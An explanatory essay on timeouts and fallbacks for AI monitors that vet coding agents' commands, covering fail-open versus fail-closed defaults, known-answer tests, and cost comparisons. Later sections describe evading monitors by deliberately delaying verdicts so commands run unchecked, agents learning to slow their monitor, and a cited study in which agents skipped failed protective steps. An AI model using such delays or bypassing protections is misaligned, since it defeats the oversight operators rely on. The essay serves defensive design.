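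That figure depends heavily on providers failing independently. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers and suggested using one as a backup for another. But Notebookcheck reports that on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's incident with ChatGPT and Codex overlapped with Anthropic's longer one for 78 minutes. Grok also had an incident that day. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) also includes Gemini, although Google posted no official notice. None of the companies had named a cause by the next day, and customers can rarely tell which infrastructure two providers share.

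### What each sign of life proves

A healthy monitor can stay silent for a long time, so the system needs evidence from the monitor that it is still working before the verdict arrives. Some signs are much stronger evidence than others.

| Sign | What it proves | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | A process is running and can reach the system | The model may be stuck |
| Refusal or error message | Something on the route to the model is answering | The model may be full or broken |
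| Streamed tokens | The model is computing | It may never reach a verdict |
| Verdict on a real command | The monitor can finish | The verdict may be wrong |
| Correct verdict on a test case | The monitor can still judge cases like that one | It may fail on longer or harder ones |

Streaming means sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so the system can time the gaps between tokens instead of the whole answer. In the 72-second example, nothing arrives for the first 27 seconds, and then a token arrives every 0.03 seconds. The system might allow 60 seconds for the first token and 5 seconds for each later one. If the monitor crashed at second 50, halfway through its answer, the system would suspect a crash at second 55.

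Microsoft's experience suggests this helps. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents in the company's model-serving systems from April to June 2025. About 60% were failures of the software that runs the models, and about 40% of those were timeouts. In one case, the front end timed out on long requests that the back end later completed. The engineers responded with measures such as streaming. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

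Streaming can't help with a monitor that answers in one token, since its first sign of progress is the verdict. Some proxies also hold back a response until it is complete. A model that keeps reasoning without reaching a decision produces a regular stream, so the system still needs a limit on total length.

Servers often send small "keep-alive" messages, or heartbeats, during a long wait. Older versions of Claude Code ignored them on some connections and counted only pieces of the response as signs of life. According to Anthropic, this made the software give up on responses while keep-alives were still arriving, and a later version fixed it. Software that accepts keep-alives avoids these false alarms, but it can take longer to notice that the model is stuck if the connection still works.

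### Monitors that answer without judging

A partial failure is harder to spot in an AI monitor than in most servers, because a broken monitor may still return something that looks like a verdict.

Sometimes the monitor's reply is unreadable. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that companies hosting the same open model report errors differently. They list wrong status codes and empty error messages among the ways a service can fail. If the software receiving the reply searches for the word "block" and treats anything else as permission, an empty reply lets the command run.

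The input may also be too long. Claude Code detects this, but other software might cut the conversation to fit. The monitor would then return a well-formed verdict on a conversation it had only partly read. Li and colleagues list truncated input as a risk of choosing a host, because the maximum length can differ between hosts of the same model.

In other cases, the verdict is only a default. Anthropic describes a fault in older versions of Claude Code where an expired login made every request to the classifier fail. Until someone renewed the login, the software denied every action it was supposed to check. Users would notice that quickly because their work would stop. If the default had been "allow", the work would have continued and the fault could have lasted much longer.

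*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a review of 150 incidents, includes a fault of this quieter kind in a system that answers questions from a company's documents. A scheduled job changed the model that indexed the documents but not the one that interpreted the questions. The system then retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. Heartbeats and response times would probably have looked normal throughout.

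### Tests with known answers

An operator can catch such faults by regularly sending the monitor commands whose correct verdicts are known. The tests must include both dangerous and harmless commands, because a monitor that always answers "block" passes every dangerous case. They should also use the same provider, instructions and reply-reading software as real commands. The system must never run a test command, even if the monitor allows it.

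The main drawback is extra work for the monitor. In the coding-agent example, the system requests 1,000 checks a day. One test a minute would add 1,440, more than doubling the load, while one every 10 minutes would add 144, or about 14%. If the system tests every 10 minutes and waits up to 2 minutes for each verdict, it detects a monitor that has stopped judging within 12 minutes, during which the agent submits about 8 real commands. A monitor that fails only some of the time can go undetected for longer.

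Short tests do not reveal faults that affect only long conversations, but long tests take up a lot of the monitor's time. Running the 72-second case once an hour would use about half as much time as all 1,000 real checks. A practical compromise is to run short tests often and long ones a few times a day. The operator should also vary the cases, because servers often store their work on a repeated input and can read it much faster the next time.

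Tests can raise false alarms too, because even a healthy monitor makes mistakes. Claude Code's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, according to Anthropic. If a monitor missed that share of its tests, 144 tests a day would produce about 8 false alarms. For frequent tests, the operator should therefore use obvious cases that the monitor reliably gets right, so that a failure is strong evidence of a fault.

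Detecting a gradual loss of judgement requires many difficult test cases, because obvious ones will not reveal it. The same classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. With so few cases, chance alone easily moves the miss rate by 5 percentage points, so reliably detecting a rise from 17% to 22% would take several hundred cases. An operator could run a set of that size whenever the model, its instructions or the provider changes.

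Known-answer tests also let the system time a monitor that reports only suspicious activity. Once the operator adds a transcript that should trigger a report, the system can start a timer.

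## What should happen when the timer runs out?

The best fallback depends on the command. The system should hold a command if running it unchecked risks more harm than stopping it would cause, and otherwise let it run. Products often apply one fallback to everything a monitor checks, and they differ on which one they use.

### What products do by default

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, fails open. It passes prompts and replies through a filter that looks for harmful content and, optionally, for attempts to manipulate the model. According to Microsoft's undated *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes if the filter is down or too slow. The response carries the ordinary success code, and only an error field inside it shows that the filter did not run. Microsoft advises developers to check for that error.

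Claude Code's auto mode fails closed. In its documentation of 24 November 2026, Anthropic states that Claude Code denies an action that gets no verdict from the server "rather than run it unreviewed". File reads and most edits in the working folder don't need a verdict, so they continue. In May 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code as abandoning the run when a conversation was too long for the classifier and no user was present to decide. According to Anthropic's page of 28 November, Claude Code now skips the action and carries on.

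Even auto mode fails open in one place. The classifier reviews the work of subagents, helpers that the main agent starts, before the main agent reads their reports. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work first.

Three other systems have published time limits:

| Monitor | Default time limit | Default fallback | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
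| Outside monitor for Copilot Studio | 1 s | The action runs | Undated prerelease pages |
| Script, web or tool hook in Claude Code | 600 s | The action goes on to the normal permission checks | 22 November 2026 |
| Kubernetes admission webhook | 10 s | Kubernetes rejects the change | Version 1.35 |

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents, and companies can connect their own monitors to it. Microsoft lets administrators choose blocking as the fallback, but according to a note on the page describing this option, the action goes ahead after one second without a verdict. On Microsoft's page for developers, a late answer likewise counts as "allow". CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a July 2026 guide to one such monitor, however, describes the fallback as whichever the administrator configured. An administrator who chose blocking should test it with a monitor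 that deliberately answers late. The monitor in the coding-agent example, with its median of 2 seconds, would miss the one-second limit on about three-quarters of commands.

Hooks are checks that Claude Code's users write, such as a script that inspects every shell command. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a script that times out does not block the command. Claude Code discards its output and continues with the normal permission checks, so the classifier or a user may still stop the command. A script that crashes, or that Claude Code can't find because of a mistyped path, has the same effect. With the default limit, a stuck script can therefore hold up the agent for ten minutes without affecting whether the command runs. Hooks that query a model get 30 seconds, and hooks that start a subagent get 60.

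Since version 2.1.295, users can set "onFailure" to "block" on script and web hooks. Timeouts, crashes, failed connections and unreadable output then count as failures and stop the command. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, a callback hook that times out blocks the action without this setting.

An older version of Kubernetes' interface allowed 30 seconds by default, and Kubernetes now encourages short timeouts. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts the number of running programs to demand, replaces the default fallback in its own checks with the permissive setting, "Ignore". According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, from version 2.13, operators who want validation every time must switch to "Fail". *Admission Controllers and Webhooks*, a set of study notes, calls "Fail" the safest setting for strict security but warns that a misconfigured check can then halt a cluster's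 operations. The check might even block the repair if it has to approve that change.

### Weighing a harmful action against a stopped one

Let p be the chance that an unreviewed command is harmful, H the cost of the harm and C the cost of stopping the command. Letting it run is cheaper on average when

p × H < C.

In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the reviewer refused about 1% of the actions it saw. This gives only a rough starting value for p, because some refusals may have been mistakes and the reviewer may have approved some harmful actions. The other figures in this table are invented.

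| Command | p | H | p × H | C | Cheaper fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $0.001 | $1 | Let it run |
| Delete a database | 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $500 | $100 | Hold it |
| Delete a database that has a tested backup | 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $10 | $100 | Let it run |
| Stop a faulty release | 1 in 100 | $500 | $5 | $10,000 | Let it run |

Reading a file might put a password in the conversation, and someone would then have to change it. Stopping the read would do a thousand times more harm than the expected harm from allowing it, so the agent in the example can read files without asking. Sending the password outside the company would require a separate command, which does need a verdict.

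Deleting the database is the opposite case. Letting the deletion run would be cheaper only if fewer than 1 in 500 such deletions were harmful, and the operator would need good evidence that the rate is that low. A backup changes the answer by reducing H to the cost of restoring the data, but only if someone has tested the backup and the agent can't delete it too.

A timeout can be a reason to raise p. Suppose the quick filter in Claude Code's classifier, which flags about 8.5% of harmless commands, also flags every harmful one. Out of 10,000 commands, 100 of them harmful, it would flag those 100 and about 840 harmless ones. If only flagged commands are late, about 11% of the late ones are harmful, and the expected harm from the deletion rises from $500 to more than $5,000. A crash unrelated to the command leaves p at 1%.

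Small risks also add up while the monitor is down. If an agent makes 1,000 checks a day and keeps working through outages, a monitor that is down 0.5% of the time will leave about 450 checks unanswered over 90 days. A fail-open system would run all 450 commands, including four or five that the monitor would have refused.

H is usually the hardest number to estimate. An operator could instead rank commands by severity, as Anthropic did when it graded harm in real sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. For the most severe commands, averages are unreliable because a company may not survive one bad outcome long enough for the savings to make up for it.

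### Blocking only what cannot be undone

An operator can avoid much of the arithmetic by letting reversible commands run and holding the rest. The *Fail Modes Guide* describes a plugin that sends an agent's messages and actions to a security service for scanning. The plugin fails closed by default, but after a failed scan one of its components blocks only tools that write or edit files or are on a list of sensitive tools. The fail-closed setting can't be combined with a mode in which the agent's own model decides whether to scan. In that mode, if the model skipped the scan during an outage, no scan would fail and the fallback would not start.

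Some actions should stay available after the timer runs out because blocking them is dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes this for robots controlled by language models. When the authorization check is unavailable, the robot can't continue its mission, but it can still take a few actions approved in advance, each under narrow conditions. It can stop moving, stop applying a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. A similar list for a coding agent could include the command that stops a faulty software release.

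The hard part is knowing which commands are reversible. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guard that applies formal rules to an agent's actions. The guard could not work out the effects of general shell commands, so it blocked them. Sometimes whether a command is reversible depends on the state of the files. For example, "git reset --hard" destroys the user's uncommitted changes, if there are any. Claude Code checks for such changes before running the command and passes the result to the classifier. A system without a verdict could rely on that check alone and hold the command only if there were uncommitted changes.

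Blocking a single reversible step can also make later steps fail. In *LEANGUARD*'s medical tests, the guard refused to let the agent register a patient, and most of the later steps then failed because the patient had not been registered. Any estimate of the harm from stopping a command should include the effects on everything that depends on it.

### Trying a second check

If the monitor doesn't answer, the system can use another one, such as a spare copy, a smaller model or a set of fixed rules. In the database example, running the deletions this second check allows is cheaper than stopping them all only if it catches at least 80% of the harmful ones. Claude Code's classifier caught 83% of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's small real-world sample, so a much simpler check probably wouldn't be good enough for deletions. It could still decide whether to allow many less serious commands.

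The agent should not decide whether a substitute is good enough. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks with a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it, and then made that step fail. In 41 of 249 runs that ended normally, the agent did the sensitive part without the protection, compared with 9 of 247 runs when the faults were random. The agent still completed the task in 39 of those 50 cases, so anyone who looked only at the result would have seen a success.

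In further tests, Ma and colleagues counted 68 runs in which the agent kept planning unprotected operations even after genuine notice that the protection was missing. When the surrounding software enforced the protection requirement, no unprotected operations got through in 576 runs, compared with 97 in the 288 runs without enforcement.

Blocking alone left some tasks unfinished that the agent could have completed safely, so Ma and colleagues also tried helping the agent find another way to meet the same requirement. The benefit varied by model. When services failed, this help raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek Flash completed with their protections intact by 22 percentage points compared with blocking alone.

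A substitute has to give the same protection as what it replaces, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a copy made after a file has changed can't be used to restore the original, and a scan of yesterday's version doesn't cover changes made since.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) takes the opposite approach in a simulated chemical plant. If a model times out, the system stops and records the failure, without retrying or switching to another model, so every result comes from the same known configuration. A company that needs its agent to keep working may not want to stop at every timeout, but it should record which check gave each verdict. Otherwise a weak substitute could replace the main monitor for weeks before anyone noticed.

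### Holding the command for later

A queue suits commands that can wait. The agent sets the command aside, does other work and returns to it when the monitor has recovered. Anthropic similarly advises continuing with read-only tasks in auto mode and coming back to the blocked action later.

The system has to check a held command against current conditions just before running it, because someone may have edited the files or withdrawn the agent's permission in the meantime. Ma and colleagues tested 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated permission, and software that checked again just before running them rejected all 112.

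A queue also needs a limit. If the agent keeps proposing commands that get no verdict, it wastes effort and builds up a backlog for when the monitor recovers. Earlier versions of Claude Code denied each such action immediately and never stopped the agent. Newer versions wait before some denials to delay the next attempt, and they end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

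### Asking a person

A person can consider context that a simple rule would miss. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guard that has run out of retries blocks the action and sends a person the full interaction history. But Anthropic's experiments suggest that people often approve dangerous commands when they see a simple prompt.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding session in which one approval prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but Claude Code's real users also approve 97% of permission prompts.

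If an operator's staff did no better than those testers, asking them about every database deletion would reduce the expected harm only from $500 to about $430. Holding the command would cost $100. People may do better when they are asked rarely and have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Operators should therefore keep prompts after a timeout rare, and explain in each one what the command would change and that the monitor has not judged it.

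The person might not answer either, so the system needs a second fallback. For anything serious, it should keep the command blocked, as Claude Code does when no one is there to see a prompt. The pause also has to prevent the action from taking effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that in five agent frameworks, actions that should have waited could still take effect while a run was paused for approval, cancelled or timed out. In such a framework, a person could click "reject" after the action had already happened.

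### When blocking leads people to remove the check

The strongest practical argument for failing open is that people get around controls that interrupt them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, with 5% of users allowing any command and another 43% allowing programs such as Python that can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

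Operators who get frustrated and switch the monitor off could easily cancel out the benefit of failing closed. Suppose many operators use a monitor that is down 0.5% of the time. If it fails open, 0.5% of their commands go unchecked. If it fails closed and more than 1 in 200 operators switch it off for good, more than 0.5% go unchecked. This assumes that nobody causes the outages on purpose and that all the operators send similar commands.

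Some people tolerate being blocked. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks. The classifier has since denied something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, and the company has kept it as the default. This account is a customer story in a product announcement. A refusal with a reason is also probably easier to accept than no answer, and none of these findings come from people whose monitor kept timing out.

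According to OpenAI, a frustrated Codex user can approve one recently denied action for a single retry instead of switching the reviewer off. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, and the retry still goes through the reviewer, which is shown the user's approval. Refusals are also less disruptive when the agent can work around them safely. Of the 7 refusals in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer alternative in 4 and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Safe alternatives help less during an outage, because many of them would also need a verdict from the reviewer.

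### When failing open goes unnoticed

People complain when a fail-closed monitor stops their work, but nothing obvious happens when a fail-open one stops checking. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. In 30 of the systems, it found code that used a default when a reply failed or was invalid, or treated the reply as a normal result.

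One case was an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The check asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy, but it returns "allow" if the reply is empty, if the software can't interpret it or if the request fails. Two later safeguards would block the action if the check reported an error, but they never do because the check has already turned the error into an approval. Similarly, STORM, a program that researches and writes articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and accepts any reply that doesn't begin with "No", including one that begins with a lowercase "no".

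Most of the fail-open code that Weng and colleagues found was much less serious. They counted 146 cases, many of which had nothing to do with safety. They judged 23 to be exploitable, and fixing the fallback would have made the attack harder in only one of those.

An operator who lets the system fail open can record every command that ran without a verdict and raise an alarm when there are several in a row. The monitor can review those commands once it recovers. A "block" verdict that arrives an hour late is still useful if someone can undo the command, which is another reason to fail open only for reversible commands.

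## What changes when an attacker or the agent chooses the delay?

When delays are accidental, a fail-open timeout lets few harmful commands through. In the log-normal example, 0.34% of live verdicts take longer than 30 seconds, so if slowness has nothing to do with what a command does, about 0.34% of harmful commands run unchecked. But if an attacker can always delay a harmful command's verdict past the timeout, all of them run unchecked, roughly 300 times as many with the same monitor and timeout. You could not see this risk in past response times, because the attacker may not have started delaying verdicts yet.

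### Why averages stop working

A longer timeout helps a great deal against accidental delays. Raising it from 30 to 60 seconds cuts the share of harmful commands that escape from 0.34% to 0.034%, and 120 seconds cuts it to about 0.002%. An attacker who can hold back a verdict indefinitely can outlast any timeout, so a longer one helps only if something limits the attacker's delays. For example, the attacker might be able to overload a shared server for at most 40 seconds before its operator cuts them off.

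Even partial control over delay matters much more than chance. Suppose an attempt to cause a delay works with probability a, and a share s of verdicts is late anyway. The share of harmful commands that run unchecked is then

a + (1 − a)·s.

If a is only 5%, this comes to 5.3%, about 16 times the accidental rate. Over 20 tries, that attacker has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one command through, compared with one in 15 from accidental delays alone. OpenAI stops a Codex run after repeated denials, and a fail-open system would need a similar limit on timeouts.

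Deliberate delay also makes a timeout evidence that the command is harmful. Suppose 1% of commands are harmful and attackers delay every one of them. Out of 10,000 commands, all 100 harmful ones time out, while slow verdicts and crashes cause about 34 timeouts among the 9,900 harmless ones. About three-quarters of the timeouts therefore involve a harmful command. File reads start from a much lower risk, 1 in 100,000 in the earlier comparison of fallbacks, so the same calculation makes only about 1 in 350 of their timeouts harmful. These shares raise the expected harm in that comparison, which used invented figures:

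| Command | Expected harm, accidental delay | Expected harm, every harmful command delayed | Cost of stopping it | Cheaper fallback under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | $0.001 | $0.29 | $1 | Let it run |
| Delete a database | $500 | $37,000 | $100 | Hold it |
| Delete a database that has a tested backup | $10 | $740 | $100 | Hold it |
| Stop a faulty release | $5 | $370 | $10,000 | Let it run |

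When an attacker or the agent chooses the delay, the only decision that changes is the one about the backed-up database. A backup limits the harm from one bad deletion. That was enough to justify letting late deletions run unchecked when 1 in 100 was harmful, but it isn't when 3 in 4 are. Operators who expect attackers should let a command run unchecked only if that would still do less harm than holding it back when every harmful command of that kind is late.

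The calculation assumes that the attacker wants the commands to run. An attacker who wants to stop the agent's work would delay harmless commands, and a timeout would then be no evidence of whether a command is dangerous.

### What an attacker gains under each policy

| What the system does after a timeout | What a deliberate delay achieves |
|---|---|
| Lets the command run | The command escapes the check |
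| Blocks the command | The agent's work stops |
| Asks a person or a weaker monitor | A less reliable judge decides |
| Restarts the monitor | A working monitor loses its unfinished work |
| Lengthens the next timeout | The system notices later crashes more slowly |
| Retries without limit | The overload can outlast the attack |

Blocking is usually the least harmful of these results, since no unchecked command runs and the work can resume later. This doesn't hold when the blocked command protects something, for example by stopping a faulty release. A long series of blocked commands may also persuade the operator to switch the monitor off, which lets the attacker get commands through unchecked, as a fail-open timeout would have.

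Handing the decision to a person when the monitor times out can be almost as bad as failing open. If an operator's monitor did as well as auto mode in Anthropic's experiment, and the operator's staff did no better than the experiment's paid testers, an attacker who caused a timeout would raise a dangerous command's chance of running from 11% to 86%.

If the timeout grows after each mistake, an attacker can slow crash detection in advance. In the variant that waits twice as long as the slowest reply so far, holding one reply for 10 minutes raises the timeout to 20 minutes. If the monitor crashes a week later, the system takes 20 minutes to suspect it. A maximum timeout prevents this, but the operator then loses the guarantee that false suspicions eventually end. Unlimited retries let the attacker do even more damage with the same effort, because a short surge can keep a server from answering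 long after the surge has ended, as happens in accidental overloads.

### Browsers that accepted silence

Web browsers relied on a fail-open check for years. A secure website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If someone may have stolen the key, the certificate authority that issued the certificate can revoke it before it expires. Browsers could ask the authority in real time whether a certificate was still valid, but most accepted it if they got no answer, a policy known as "soft-fail".

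In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system with 244 certificate set-ups. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when it could not get revocation information, and no mobile browser checked for revocation at all.

A stolen key is useful only to someone who can intercept traffic between a user and the site, for example through a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. That person can usually also block the browser's revocation check with the certificate authority. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, therefore compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". It might work 99% of the time and still fail whenever an attacker is present. The check was also slow, taking about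 300 milliseconds at the median and almost a second on average.

Rejecting certificates when no answer came would have caused other problems. Hotel Wi-Fi networks, for example, often show a secure login page while blocking access to the authorities. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that attackers could have taken many websites offline by overwhelming one authority's servers. Liu, Tome and colleagues disagreed, arguing that rejection would warn users and put pressure on unreliable authorities, and that authorities could spread copies of their answers widely enough to withstand such attacks. A company that runs its own monitor has a stronger case for blocking than a browser maker had, because it doesn't depend on many outside organisations to answer.

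Soft-fail still has some value when the attacker can't cause the silence. ImperialViolet gives the example of a signed program that arrives by email. Intercepting the recipient's revocation check is much harder than sending the email, so the check still stops some attackers. Similarly, a fail-open monitor offers some protection against an outsider who can plant instructions on a web page but can't delay the verdict.

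Browsers have since moved away from real-time checks. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all publicly logged certificates that have been revoked and checks it locally. The list is updated every 12 hours, which takes about 300 kilobytes a day. As Mozilla moved 80% of checks to this method, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds. An attacker can still block the updates. But as ImperialViolet pointed out about a similar list in Chrome, the attacker has to do so continuously from the moment of revocation. That is harder than blocking a real-time check, which the attacker has to do only during the attack.

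Whether a command is harmful often depends on its context, so a monitor can't rely entirely on a fixed list of rules. But a system can store some rules locally, such as never deleting the production database, and apply them whether or not the monitor answers.

### Short bursts against a known timer

An attacker who knows a system's timers can do a lot of damage with little traffic. TCP, a protocol that carries much of the internet's data, resends whatever the receiver doesn't acknowledge in time. After heavy losses, the sender waits at least the recommended minimum of one second before trying again, and it doubles the wait if that attempt fails too. These waits give a crowded network time to recover, but they are predictable, and many connections share the same minimum.

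*Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks* (Kuzmanovic and Knightly, 2003) showed that short bursts of traffic, timed to match this wait, can keep a connection from recovering. In an experiment between Lausanne and Zurich, bursts of a tenth of a second cut a connection's speed from 9.8 to 1.2 megabits per second. The attacking traffic averaged 0.9 megabits per second, about a tenth of what the link could carry. In simulations, a router defence that looked for unusually heavy senders missed comparable attacks because it measured traffic over longer periods. Measuring over shorter periods would have flagged many innocent bursts. *Low Rate TCP Targeted DoS Attack Disrupts Internet Routing* (Zhang) showed that this kind of traffic could disrupt the sessions routers use to exchange routes in a test network.

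Randomising the timers seems an obvious remedy, and AWS recommends it for preventing accidental bursts of retries. It helps less against an attacker who adapts. Kuzmanovic and Knightly modelled many connections whose minimum waits vary evenly between a and b seconds. Under the most damaging timing, the connections together still get a share of the link equal to

(b − a) / b.

If the waits range from 1 to 1.5 seconds, many connections together keep a third of their normal traffic, while a single connection keeps only 17%. A wider range would protect many connections better but would slow recovery from ordinary losses.

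A system that retries a monitor on a fixed schedule is similarly vulnerable, because a few brief interruptions that coincide with the retries can delay it for much longer than they last. Randomizing the time between retries reduces this delay, but the command still needs a safe fallback in case every attempt fails.

### Delay that stays inside the timeout

An attacker may prefer never to trigger the timeout. This can happen in replicated systems, which run the same service on several machines and are designed to keep working even if some machines behave maliciously. In many of these systems, one machine acts as leader and the others replace it if it takes too long. A malicious leader can avoid replacement by always answering just in time.

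*Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2011) found that faulty machines could severely slow some protocols that still met the formal requirements of safety and liveness. Liveness requires only that the work finishes eventually. *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) reported that a single faulty client or server could make four leading protocols practically unusable. In the slides for the talk, PBFT, one of the four, handles 62,000 operations a second at best and 1,000 with a faulty leader.

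The same tactic would work on the coding agent. If an attacker adds 25 seconds to each 2-second verdict, 40 commands take 18 minutes instead of 80 seconds. That is almost as slow as waiting for a dead monitor, yet no timer expires. Amir and colleagues' own protocol, Prime, addresses this by having the other machines use current network delays to calculate how fast the leader should be. An operator could similarly raise an alarm when typical response times rise, even if every verdict arrives in time.

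Delay can also make a true message misleading. *IoT Phantom-Delay Attacks* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) tested 50 popular home devices, including locks, cameras and motion sensors. The attacker controlled one device on the home's Wi-Fi network and could hold back other devices' messages but could not forge or alter them. All 50 were vulnerable, and the delays that raised no alarm ranged from under a minute to hours. Encryption protected the messages' contents, but a separate part of the software kept time, so neither part detected that a genuine message was old. In one demonstration, the system unlocked a door because it had not yet received the message reporting that the resident had left.

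Fu and colleagues recommend timestamping each message and shortening the timeouts. A timestamp lets the receiver reject an old message, but a delayed fire alarm still arrives late. Shorter timeouts require more frequent messages, and one light bulb that checked its connection more than once every 2 seconds used over 150 megabytes of data an hour.

An attacker could likewise hold back a genuine "allow" verdict, still within the timeout, until the files it refers to have changed.

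### What a signed heartbeat can prove

A monitor can sign its heartbeats with a secret key so that nobody else can forge them, but the signature does not show when the monitor sent them. *Attacks on CoAP* (Preuß Mattsson, 2022), a draft about a protocol for small devices, distinguishes freshness from protection against replay. Sequence numbers can stop an attacker from delivering the same message twice, but a message that arrives for the first time may still be old.

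The system can get a fresh heartbeat by sending the monitor a new random number every 10 seconds and asking for a signed reply that contains it. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, so a valid one proves that the monitor was running after the system sent the number. Suppose the system trusts the monitor only while it has a reply to a number sent within the last 20 seconds. If the monitor crashes at noon, it can't answer any number sent after that. An attacker could save its last reply and deliver it late, but the system would still stop trusting the monitor within 20 seconds of the crash. This limit holds however badly the network behaves, and it requires only the system's own clock.

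The same attacker can make a live monitor look dead for as long as they can hold back its replies. A missing reply is therefore only weak evidence that the monitor is dead, although a fresh signed message is strong evidence that it is alive. By blocking replies, the attacker can make a fail-open system run a command, because it runs commands when nothing arrives. A fail-closed system runs a command only when it receives a message the attacker can't forge.

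The monitor should sign its verdicts too, and each signature should cover the exact command and a fresh random number. Otherwise an attacker could save an "allow" and deliver it for a later command. Certificate checks had a similar weakness because the authorities' signed answers stayed valid for days. According to ImperialViolet, an attacker could keep presenting a "good" answer from before the certificate was revoked until that answer expired. A shorter validity period limits this but causes more false suspicions when the network is slow.

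Signatures also fail if the agent can read the monitor's key, because the agent could then sign heartbeats for a dead monitor. A signed heartbeat, like any other, may also come from a program whose model is stuck.

### Slowing a monitor that is still alive

A signed heartbeat can't reveal that someone is making the monitor's work harder, because the monitor still replies. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders can greatly slow AI monitors with specially written content that the agent reads. Limiting how much the monitor may write keeps its response time down. But if the monitor reaches the limit without a verdict, the fallback decides what happens, and Zhou and colleagues note that the attacker then gets either a missed check or a stopped agent.

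Cutting off runaway computation can still save a lot of time. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads another model's reasoning as it appears and stops the model when the reasoning goes wrong. In one test, an attack kept an unmonitored model busy for more than 428 seconds, and the monitor cut this to less than 4. In another case, the monitor received a long loop of reasoning as a single step, and the total time rose from 42 to 50 seconds. They suggest dividing the reasoning by length to prevent this.

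In those tests the monitor interrupted the model it was watching. When the monitor is the slow model, the surrounding system has to interrupt it, for example by counting the tokens it streams and stopping it at a limit. A monitor that answers with a single token is harder to slow by inducing long outputs. A long input can still delay it, but the system can measure the input beforehand.

Other users of the monitor's server can also delay it. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that requests designed to produce very long answers, alone, made other users wait only about 3–5.7% longer for their first token, even when half to three-quarters of all requests were of this kind. Other patterns of load delayed everyone much more. An operator can avoid this risk by running the monitor on computers that strangers can't use, although the agents could still overload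 it.

### When the agent causes the delay

Zhou and colleagues tested outside attackers, so their results do not show whether an agent would slow its monitor without outside influence. An agent could do so even without trying. After hours of work, as in the earlier 72-second example, it would push its monitor past a 30-second timeout, and under a fail-open policy its command would run unchecked.

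Training could teach an agent to repeat behavior that accidentally slows the monitor. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks. If the monitor fails open during training, runs in which it times out will probably succeed more often, because nothing blocks them. Training would then reinforce whatever made the monitor slow, such as keeping long outputs in the conversation, even if the agent never reasoned about the monitor. This prediction is based on how training works, and the experiments on slowed monitors don't test it.

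A developer can remove the incentive by failing closed during training. The agent would then lose time whenever the monitor was slow, so it would have a reason to keep its commands easy to check. It also helps if the surrounding software, rather than the agent, chooses which parts of the conversation the monitor reads.

### Telling deliberate delay from bad luck

An operator can rarely tell from one late verdict whether anyone caused the delay, but many late verdicts may reveal a pattern. Most of them still arrive eventually, so the operator can compare them with the punctual ones. If delay is unrelated to what a command does, both groups should contain about the same share of "block" verdicts. In the log-normal example, about 338 live verdicts miss the 30-second timeout in 100 days. If the monitor blocks 1% of commands, about 3 of those verdicts should be "block", and 30 would be far too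 many to explain by chance.

Slow verdicts alone don't prove an attack, because some monitors reason longer about suspicious commands. To narrow down the cause, the operator can send the same commands and conversations to a spare copy of the monitor over a different network. If the spare answers in 2 seconds, the original delay probably came from the network or from load on the first monitor. If the spare is slow too, the cause is probably in the material it has to read, and a person should look at that material. If a verdict never arrives, the operator can check the monitor's log to see whether it sent one.

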